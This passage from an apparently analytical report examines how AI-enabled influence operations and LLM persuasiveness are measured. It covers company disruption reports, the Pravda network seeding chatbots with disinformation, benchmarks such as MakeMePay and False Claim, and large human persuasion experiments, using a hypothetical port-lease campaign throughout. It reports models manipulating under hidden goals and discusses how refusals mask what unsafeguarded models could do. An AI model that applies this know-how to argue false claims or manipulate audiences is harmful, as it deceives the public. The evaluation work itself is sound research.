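Careless operators are probably easier to catch. The investigation of the International Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts, which led OpenAI to the institute's website. Of 36 articles sampled there, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. OpenAI says the use of AI helped expose the wider operation. Someone who ran a downloaded model and wrote original articles would have left fewer clues. Operators who ask only for everyday help, such as translation, are also hard to spot. They account for a meaningful share of threat activity, according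 to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Companies then choose which cases to publish, which can bias the results in the opposite direction. Anthropic's preference for notable cases presumably makes successful operations more likely to appear in its reports. An invented example shows how the two kinds of selection interact. Of 1,000 AI-assisted operations, 800 are careless and 200 are careful. Five per cent of the careless ones and 40% of the careful ones reach a large audience, so 120 operations, or 12%, succeed. A company catches half of the careless operations and a tenth of the careful ones.

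| Group | Operations | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All operations | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Caught by the company | 420 | 28 | 7% |
| Published, if the company reports every success and a quarter of the failures | 126 | 28 | 22% |

An estimate of the success rate would be too low if it were based on everything the company caught, and too high if it were based only on the company's published reports. We can't tell which error is larger in practice without knowing how OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish.

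Early intervention also makes low engagement hard to interpret. If a developer bans an operator in the second week, the low engagement is weak evidence of what would have happened by the tenth. Platforms intervene too. The user who targeted Sanae Takaichi reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Of the operation's memes that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, the most popular had 108 views.

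This explanation fits the LKM network less well. Anthropic describes its intervention there as early, but the network was already publishing in September 2025, and the report covers only disruptions from December onwards. The sites therefore had nearly three months or longer to find readers, about as long as the port firm has before its referendum.

Fake engagement mostly leads to overestimates of reach. For example, the millions of views on the Malaysian platform's dashboard may include fake ones supplied by its operators. Operations can also mislead investigators. OpenAI had placed the Russian operation Stop News in Category Three, partly because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) that the French government agency VIGINUM and others later showed these partnerships were probably fictional.

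We should also compare any failed operation with earlier ones, because many operations failed before language models existed. In 2020 the research company Graphika described Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that had posted more than 2,500 items on some 300 platforms over six years. Hardly any attracted measurable engagement. The main exception was a set of leaked documents on UK-US trade talks, which British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presented at a press conference during the 2019 election campaign. An investigator who sampled a few hundred of the other posts would have judged the operation harmless.

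If success is this uneven, a model could help by giving operators more attempts. The LKM network is a rough test of this. Anthropic found no breakout among at least 8,913 articles. When something has not happened in n independent attempts, statisticians often use 3/n as an upper limit for its probability, with 95% confidence. Here that gives about 0.03%, or one breakout per 3,000 articles. But the same sites and accounts distributed all the articles, so they were not really independent, and the limit applies at best to more articles from the same network.

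The reports suggest that AI-written posts from new accounts with few followers usually get little attention, but that operators who already have access to an audience can reach it with AI-written text. They therefore don't show that AI-written influence operations fail in general. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

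### Operations that don't need to go viral

Some operators don't want a mass audience, so a low category on the Breakout Scale doesn't mean they failed. In April 2025, after disrupting a commercial service that ran fake personas for political clients, Anthropic suggested that investigators also needed ways to assess relationship building and community integration. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) builds on that suggestion and proposes a framework that covers both, as well as information that ends up inside AI models.

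Relationship building matters when an operator wants to influence particular people. The operators who cloned an Iranian activist's account, for example, sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. That is a small audience by measures of public spread, but contacts inside Iran who discuss politics with an impostor could be in serious danger. The Emirati operation wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. The testimony was meant for diplomats, and Anthropic could not confirm what effect it had on them.

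Community integration means that real members of a group come to accept a fake account as one of their own. One of the Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report had a Facebook plan that emphasized trustworthy personas with ordinary daily lives. In the port operation, an invented fisherman might spend two months discussing fuel prices in a local group before mentioning the lease. An investigator could record how many real members reply to him, whether they ask for his opinion and whether they defend him when someone doubts that he exists, most of which view counts would miss.

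An operation can also gain credibility by using the names of real experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, reports that the International Burke Institute listed at least three current and former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Citations by journalists or officials would be a more useful measure of such an institution's reach than likes.

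The 2026 proposal relies on case studies. According to its abstract, the framework can accurately measure impact where the Breakout Scale falls short. Case studies can show that the framework describes features the older scale ignores. To show that it measures them accurately, researchers would need independent evidence of impact, such as interviews with people who received the messages. That evidence is scarce, and much of it is in private conversations. For now, the framework may therefore be more useful as a list of things to look for than as a score.

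Content aimed at AI systems depends least on people sharing it widely. The main example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that it publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet NewsGuard reported that its English-language site averaged only 955 visitors a month. The volume makes more sense if the articles are meant for programs that collect training data for language models, or for chatbots that search the web before they answer.

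A network of websites that hardly anyone visits would probably get Category Two on the Breakout Scale, but a chatbot that repeats its claims could pass them on to people who have never heard of it. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller problem. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. These references tended to appear in answers about narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered, which suggests that the chatbots lacked better sources, not that the network had manipulated them.

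The choice of questions explains part of the disagreement. NewsGuard includes leading questions and requests to write up a false claim as if it were true, which ordinary users may rarely make. Neither study measures reach, which depends on how many people ask about these topics and receive an answer based on a Pravda site. Only the companies that run the chatbots have the records to count them.

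## Persuasiveness scored by AI judges and simulated people

If some of the port firm's articles reach residents, the articles must still turn those readers against the lease. Most automated tests of persuasion use software in place of human readers. The review *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) covers 30 such methods from 27 papers. Researchers use them because experiments on people are slow and expensive, and because it would be unethical to talk volunteers into some of the beliefs that matter most.

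### Four ways to produce a score

An AI judge can compare two texts and pick the more persuasive one. In a method called Rationale, the tester gives a model a debate topic and two arguments for the same side, and tells it which one to recommend for a speech. The model writes its reasons, and the judge compares them with the reasons GPT-4 wrote for the same choice. The judge sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever text comes first. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins, so 50% means the model is as persuasive as GPT-4.

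Judges can also grade whole conversations. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 5, with the top score for arguments that "transform the persuadee's perspective". When Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted this method for their comparison, the score did not directly include the persuadee's final decision, so a persuader could score well even if the persuadee said no.

A small model trained on human ratings can also score persuasiveness. People read pairs of texts and mark the more persuasive one, and the scorer learns to predict their choices. In the Rewrite Text method, a language model rewrites 230 human-written texts to make them more persuasive, and the trained scorer compares each new version with the original. The scores draw on human opinion only about which text seems more persuasive, and readers can call a text persuasive without changing their minds.

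Seeming persuasive is also different from arguing well. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) collected 9,702 human judgements on UK political debates between 13 people and nine versions of language models. The models took the top nine places for persuasiveness but fell well down the ranking when winners were decided under formal debate rules.

In a third design, a simulated persuadee reports its own stance. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, ask it to rate a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) before and after a conversation. They divide the change by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

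score = (after − before) / (5 − before) if support rises or stays the same

score = (after − before) / (before − 1) if support falls

If the claim is that the port country should reject the lease, moving a persuadee from 2 to 4 gives the persuader a score of 2/3, or 0.67, while moving one from 4 to 5 gives it a score of 1. The persuader therefore scores higher for making a supporter slightly firmer than for winning over an opponent, though the port firm would probably value the latter more.

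Finally, a fixed rule can be used to score the outcome of a conversation. In OpenAI's MakeMePay game, the tested model plays a con artist and a simulated persuadee holds an imaginary $100. They exchange messages for up to ten turns, and the persuadee can donate by writing a payment tag. A program extracts the amount from the tag, or another model does so if the persuadee mentions a sum without the tag. The score is the average donation. This method doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of an argument, but the simulated persuadee loses nothing by giving the money away. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) adapted the game for human participants, who were also told that no real money was at stake.

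### How far nine methods agree

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine methods on fifteen models, using GPT-4.1 mini as every persuadee and GPT-4o as every judge. In the table, general capability is the average score on two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the models and their ranking by general capability.

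| Method | What the model has to do | What produces the score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Persuadee's stance before and after | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | AI judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Persuadee's stated intention, early and late | 0.63 |
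| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Scorer trained on human ratings | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword without noticing | Rule and AI judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | AI judge | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Obtain a donation as a con artist | Rule | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Make a false factual claim convincing | Persuadee's answer to a question | −0.57 |
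| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The other two debaters' answers | Not calculated |

The methods use different units, such as dollars and win rates, so the researchers compared rankings instead of scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the models move between two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one method ranks five models A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and another ranks them B, D, C, A, E. The differences are 3, 1, 0, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 14, and ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30. That is close to the average of 0.25 that Dementaviciute and colleagues found among their eight reliable methods. But the result depends heavily on both methods ranking E last, and without E, ρ falls to −0.40.

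The results were similar for the real models. Most methods placed the smallest models near the bottom and disagreed about the others. The average correlation between the methods' rankings was 0.35 for the ten models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. It was 0.00 for the five frontier models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5), which are the models regulators worry about most. Some pairs of methods agreed on these five and others reversed the order, so on average one ranking didn't help predict another. Five models is a small sample, and the methods might agree more on a different five.

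Noise does not seem to explain the disagreement, because most of the methods give consistent results across two halves of their items. Each half is noisier than the full test, so a standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), converts the correlation r between the halves into the split-half reliability of the full test. For example, a correlation of 0.70 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.82.

The eight reliable methods had consistency scores between 0.82 and 0.99. Methods this consistent could have correlated with each other at 0.86 or more, but no pair exceeded 0.73, and the researchers' correction for noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. Allowing for the added uncertainty from the choice of models, the average could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.50, still below the usual threshold of 0.7.

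Highly reliable scores can still have a consistent bias, such as when a judge always scores longer answers higher. A method's average can also be reliable even when its parts disagree. Reduce Meat has one persona who is easy to persuade and one who is hard, and the model rankings for the two correlate at −0.30. Each persona had only 40 conversations per model, so some of this disagreement is probably chance, but the best model for convincing undecided residents may not be the best for convincing the lease's supporters.

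Mislead Debate, the ninth method, had a reliability of 0.74, partly because the researchers limited the length of each message. When they removed the limit, reliability rose to 0.93. The new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one, so the length limit had largely determined which models looked persuasive.

### Willingness and ability in a single score

The False Claim results are the clearest example of what a low score can leave out. The tested model receives a question with a false answer and writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. It writes one paragraph for each of eleven persuasion strategies on each of 120 questions, for a total of 1,320. The persuadee reads each paragraph and answers the question, and the score is the share of its answers that repeat the false one.

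Many models refused to argue for the false claim or corrected it instead. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both refusals and corrections, models declined between 12% (EXAONE 4.0.1 32B) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of requests. Models that declined more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.81).

Dementaviciute and colleagues then looked only at the paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's paragraphs convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. In general, the models that declined most often appeared to be the most persuasive when they did argue.

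If a declined paragraph never convinces anyone, the score is a product:

score = share of attempts in which the model argues × success rate when it argues

GPT-5.6 Sol argued about 36% of the time and succeeded in about 91% of those attempts, so its combined score is about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and had the median success rate would score 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%, and would look much more persuasive. The two rates also can't be recovered from the product, because a model that argued 91% of the time and succeeded in 36% of those attempts would also score 33%.

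An operator whose model does not refuse only needs to know the success rate. For a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that always argued as asked, the best guess would be closer to 91% than to 33%. It might be lower than 91%, because the current model may decline the claims that are hardest to defend. But even if it succeeded on only half of the paragraphs it now declines, its overall rate would be 0.36 × 0.91 + 0.64 × 0.50, or about 65%. A low score for a released model is therefore evidence about its safeguards and puts no upper limit on what the same model could do without them.

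The port firm can use only the models it can get, so how often the released model complies also matters. Claude Fable 5.1 would be frustrating to use if it declined 84% of the firm's requests. But it still argued for the false claim in roughly 210 of its 1,320 paragraphs, and the firm may need only a few good articles.

Refusals also distort the comparison between methods. Leaving out direct refusals raises the average correlation between methods only from 0.25 to 0.34, and more than half of that gain comes from one result, Claude Fable 5.1's refusal of every game of MakeMeSay. But this adjustment does not cover models that correct a claim without refusing. Scoring False Claim only on paragraphs that argue as asked raises its average correlation with the other methods from −0.26 to 0.38. Because False Claim is in 7 of the 28 pairs of reliable methods, this change would raise the overall average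 by about 0.16. Both adjustments together would bring it to roughly 0.5. Willingness may therefore explain much more of the disagreement than the figure for direct refusals suggests, but probably not all of it.

Developers can separate the two factors by testing a helpful-only model, as Anthropic does in its simulated campaigns. OpenAI has run MakeMePay on models before and after safety measures. Most academic researchers have access only to released models, but they can still report how often a model argued as asked and how often it then succeeded. Five of the seven academic studies behind the nine methods do not mention refusals.

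### Manipulation in different settings

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a single measure of a model's willingness to manipulate could be used to adjust every other score. The study tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. In Sales, the model answers a buyer's questions about a product that may have known defects. In Debate, it argues for a false claim before three simulated jurors while Claude Opus 4.7 argues for the truth. Other environments involve bargaining over tokens or rating job candidates on a committee.

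The researchers ranked the models in each environment by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it. Between pairs of the first five environments, the average rank correlation was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The model that manipulated most in Debate manipulated least in Sales, and the correlation between those two rankings was −0.54.

A correlation across six models has a standard error of about 0.45 when the true value is zero, so the −0.54 could easily be chance. The average over ten pairs is somewhat better evidence. The Sales score is the share of false or misleading answers, while the Debate score depends on whether the jurors' beliefs move. Debate therefore partly measures ability, so the low average isn't a pure measure of willingness.

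Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the rewards and the difficulty of each task. In Debate, difficulty meant how far the jurors' starting views were from the false claim, and it affected the outcome four times as much as the next strongest factor. If real audiences respond like these jurors, what the port's residents already think of the lease could matter more than how the firm instructs its model.

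### Persuasiveness or general capability

Some persuasion methods mostly reproduce a ranking that testers could get from ordinary capability tests. Across the fifteen models, Subjective Opinion has a correlation of 0.90 with general capability, higher than its correlation with any other persuasion method.

A link with capability is reasonable, since good arguments require knowledge and an ability to follow instructions. But it makes agreement between methods hard to interpret, because two rankings may correlate through capability even if they don't both measure persuasiveness. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56, but the correlation fell to −0.01 once Dementaviciute and colleagues statistically removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts. Across all eight reliable methods, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

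More capable models tend to score lower on False Claim because they decline its task more often. Among paragraphs that argue as asked, the more capable models do better here too. Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same split across methods, ranking among the top two models on four of the five methods based on honest argument but among the bottom two on all three reliable methods based on manipulation.

### Comparing the judges with people

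Human ratings give some support for using AI judges. For Rationale, GPT-4o's verdicts matched 77% of 211 human verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The original study's judge scored 0.46 on the same data. The other two methods that rely on a judge have no published human verdicts for comparison.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that its judge gave higher scores to arguments that had changed someone's mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that succeed. But the judge probably also read the original poster's responses, and it is easier to recognise that someone has been persuaded than to predict it.

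Simulated persuadees also do well on the narrower test of whether they report their stance accurately. Bozdag and colleagues had people read 125 conversations and infer the persuadee's position. The readers chose the same category as the persuadee (agree, disagree or neutral) 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. *ToMAP* (2025) found 78% agreement in a similar check. These results mean that a persuadee that reports a change of mind also writes like someone who has changed their mind, but they don't show whether the same argument would have persuaded a person.

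*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether language models are persuaded by the same arguments as people, using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and decided for each reply whether it had changed their view. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.5 − 0.411) / 0.5, or 0.18. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.08.

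Judging the models by these numbers may be a little harsh. The models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written, and a person might also struggle to predict which reply would persuade a stranger. Chen and colleagues did not test people on this task. The forum's users also differ from most voters, because they have asked to have their minds changed.

Individual differences explain the systematic gaps between people and models less easily. People were more open to replies that added new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of people but 24% of models, although such replies made up only 1% of the sample. The models also gave expertise and authority more weight than people did. A test with simulated residents might therefore undervalue the port firm's story about a fisherman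 losing his mooring and overvalue an article that quotes a shipping professor.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other much more than with people. This weakens the common robustness check of repeating a test with a different model. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the model playing their persuadee with a Claude model, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83 on the two methods they tried. This suggests that the choice between the two models has a limited effect on the rankings, but both models could be making the same mistake.

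Simulated persuadees may also give in too easily. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who discussed an issue with a chatbot changed their opinions by 0.12 points more than a control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbots' stated positions moved by 1.2 points. In Benign Request, the simulated persuadee also accepted almost everything until the testers told it to resist.

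Using simulated people who are easily persuaded can change how persuaders rank, because some persuaders benefit more than others. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared six persuaders, including a program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Against two kinds of ordinary language-model persuadee, this program ranked first with one and second with the other, ahead of several frontier models. In one case, the repeated sentence moved a persuadee's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it.

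Moore and colleagues also built a persuadee that tracks several connected beliefs and updates each one using fixed equations. The repeating program came last against this persuadee, which is a more plausible result but doesn't establish that the new persuadee is accurate. Its average error in matching the final beliefs of real people who had started from similar views was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for an ordinary persuadee. The researchers call their findings provisional. Their evidence that ordinary persuadees can produce absurd rankings is stronger than their evidence for the new one.

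### What the methods remain useful for

Automated methods can separate very weak persuaders from capable ones, as long as both argue as asked. Bozdag and colleagues found that their method ranked three Claude models in the same order as an earlier experiment with human raters. A ranking of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is only mild support, but the general agreement about the smallest models also supports the claim. A developer could use cheap automated tests to choose which of many model versions to test on people.

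These tests are also good for tracking a model's willingness to support false claims. If a new version supports 60% of the claims and the old one supported 20%, its safeguards have changed, whether or not the simulated person behaves like a real one. The test by Kowal and colleagues has the same advantage because it scores only attempts to persuade.

Comparing frontier models on these scores requires more than one task, and the tasks should resemble the harm in question. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals and corrections separately from success, showing how closely the scores follow general capability, and checking the results with more than one judge or persuadee and, where possible, with people. For the port operation, a relevant test would use a single news article about a local issue, written in the country's language and read by someone who already has an opinion.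 None of the nine methods is very close to that test, and a ten-turn conversation with a con artist is especially far from it.

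## Persuasion experiments on human participants

A simulated resident may give in to arguments that a real one would ignore. Several researchers have avoided that problem by testing models on thousands of people. Their results are the best evidence that AI-written arguments change minds, but the port firm could not recreate most of the experiments' conditions.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

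Researchers recruit people, usually through a survey company, and assign them at random to groups. One group reads a message or talks to a chatbot that argues for a position, and a control group does not. Everyone then says how much they agree with the position. Random assignment should give the groups similar views on average at the start, so the difference between them afterwards is the persuasion effect. Researchers usually report it in percentage points or in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

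*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* describes an experiment with GPT-3. In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans about six claims from covert propaganda that probably came from Iran or Russia. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Each participant read articles about two of the claims and, as a control, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything.

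| What participants had read about the claim | Share who agreed with it | Persuasion effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24.4% | |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% | 43.5 − 24.4 = 19.1 points |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 47.4 − 24.4 = 23.0 points |

Of every 100 people who read a GPT-3 article, about 24 would have agreed with its claim anyway and 19 agreed because of the article. If the article turned nobody against its claim, it persuaded 19 of the 76 people who would not otherwise have agreed, or about a quarter.

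GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda, partly because two of the 18 did not make the intended claim. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers also improved the prompts and counted only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure is probably too high, because they used the same survey answers to pick the best articles and to calculate the average, whereas an operator would have to guess in advance which article would do best.

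GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It showed that a model from 2020 could already write articles almost as persuasive as real covert propaganda. The effects may have been large partly because few participants had a settled opinion about Saudi funding for the border wall.

### Messages and conversations

The port firm could publish articles or have its invented residents talk to real ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the two. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

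Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of conversing with it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it 3.6 points more. Conversations were therefore about 50% more persuasive, but they took nine minutes on average and gave participants far more to read, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of talking back and forth from the benefit of a longer argument.

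Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. In three experiments with 4,829 participants, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that static AI-written messages shifted attitudes on policies including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

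The choice of model made a moderate difference in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive, at 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version scored 8.6. The two versions are probably the same size, so the gain seems to come from how OpenAI trained the later one. By comparison, the researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points. They also raised a small downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to 9 by having another model select its most persuasive replies. An operator who can't use a leading commercial model might therefore lose only a little persuasiveness.

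### AI against human persuaders

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. The researchers assigned each participant a topic, such as school uniforms, and a side to defend. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

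When GPT-4 had these personal details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. If two opponents are evenly matched, the odds that either is the more persuasive are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives odds of 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 64.4%. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Without the personal details, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform people.

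The much larger 2025 study found that personalisation added only 0.43 points out of 100, whereas this result suggested a large effect. The two designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Salvi and colleagues had no control group that skipped the debate, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from preventing that shift. The researchers also measured opinions only before and just after the debate, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage lasted.

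Most of the human debaters in that study were ordinary survey participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with more skilled human persuaders, including four world debating champions and 19 professional canvassers whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model, and the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table gives the effects on opinions about UK policies.

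| Persuader | Persuasion effect, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About the same as the coached debaters |
| AI without limits | About 12.9 |

The result in the second-to-last row largely explains the result in the last one. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters.

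For the port firm, this matters more for chats than for articles, because a freelancer has days to write an article and can make it as long as the model's. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text, although a paid commenter could. The result is good evidence that a model would be more persuasive than the firm's staff in live text conversations, but weak evidence that it would write more persuasive articles. This fits Wack and colleagues' finding that DC Weekly's articles were about equally persuasive before and after the switch to AI.

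The experiments also included a decision with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The stakes were small, but politeness is a less plausible explanation for a donation than for a survey answer.

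### Voters and manipulation

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump voters, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they had some chance to be on their guard.

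In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal. The control group instead read cards that argued for one side, so the results measure how much the model's effect exceeds that of a one-sided text, not its total effect.

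On public policy, participants who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to strengthen or reverse their view in the intended direction, and to agree to sign a petition. They were not significantly more likely to give money to a campaign group. The model had its largest advantage over the cards in finance and its smallest in health, where one version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from British participants may be a poor guide to results in the port country.

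Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition and gave it only the hidden goal in another. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies in the first condition contained techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% in the second. Yet the model changed participants' beliefs about equally often in both conditions. A test that counts manipulative replies would have rated the first condition much more dangerous. The researchers also state that they did not assess the use of models to write material for influence campaigns, so their results are only indirect evidence about operations like the port firm's.

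### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the 2025 study, models were most persuasive when they made many claims that were factual or appeared to be. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to focus on information raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a larger increase than telling it to use stories or moral appeals.

The information prompt also reduced the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

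False claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one by Lin and colleagues, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely explanation is that a model asked for many claims runs short of true ones.

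Participants were also bad at noticing errors. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. True and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. If residents of the port country are similar, the firm's accurate article about the accident could persuade them as well as its invented one about the harbour.

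### What differs outside a survey

All these participants had agreed to pay attention. In the 2026 study, they earned about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so money isn't the only reason people keep talking. Still, they had signed up for a survey and passed a writing check, and none of these studies measured how many strangers would start such a conversation unpaid.

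In a hypothetical example, the firm messages residents as an imaginary fisherman, and 2 in every 100 talk to him long enough for their views to shift by 12.9 points. The average effect across everyone messaged is 0.26 points. Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the number of people who answer would raise this to 0.52 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades them. The firm would therefore probably gain more from reaching more people than from using a better model.

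Participants also had little reason to distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how a warning about political bias affects persuasion. GPT-4.1 talked to 2,144 Americans with a mistaken belief about economics and tried to correct it. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those told that the model was biased against their party, a 28% smaller drop. People who saw this warning also wrote more and argued more.

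The true reduction may be somewhat larger. The researchers selected people for holding a mistaken belief, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounts for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%. Either way, most of the effect remained. A covert operation hides its sponsor to avoid this kind of distrust, so the reduction may apply mainly after someone exposes the operation. Before then, residents who find the fisherman odd can still ignore him, an option participants did not have.

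In these experiments, nobody else joined the conversation to defend the other side. In the port country, the lease's supporters would also campaign, and residents would talk to their neighbours. The hardening Salvi and colleagues observed suggests that people can become more committed to a position when they have to defend it in public. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could persuade people to favour either candidate, so rival campaigns with similar models might also partly cancel each other out, but the study did not test them against each other.

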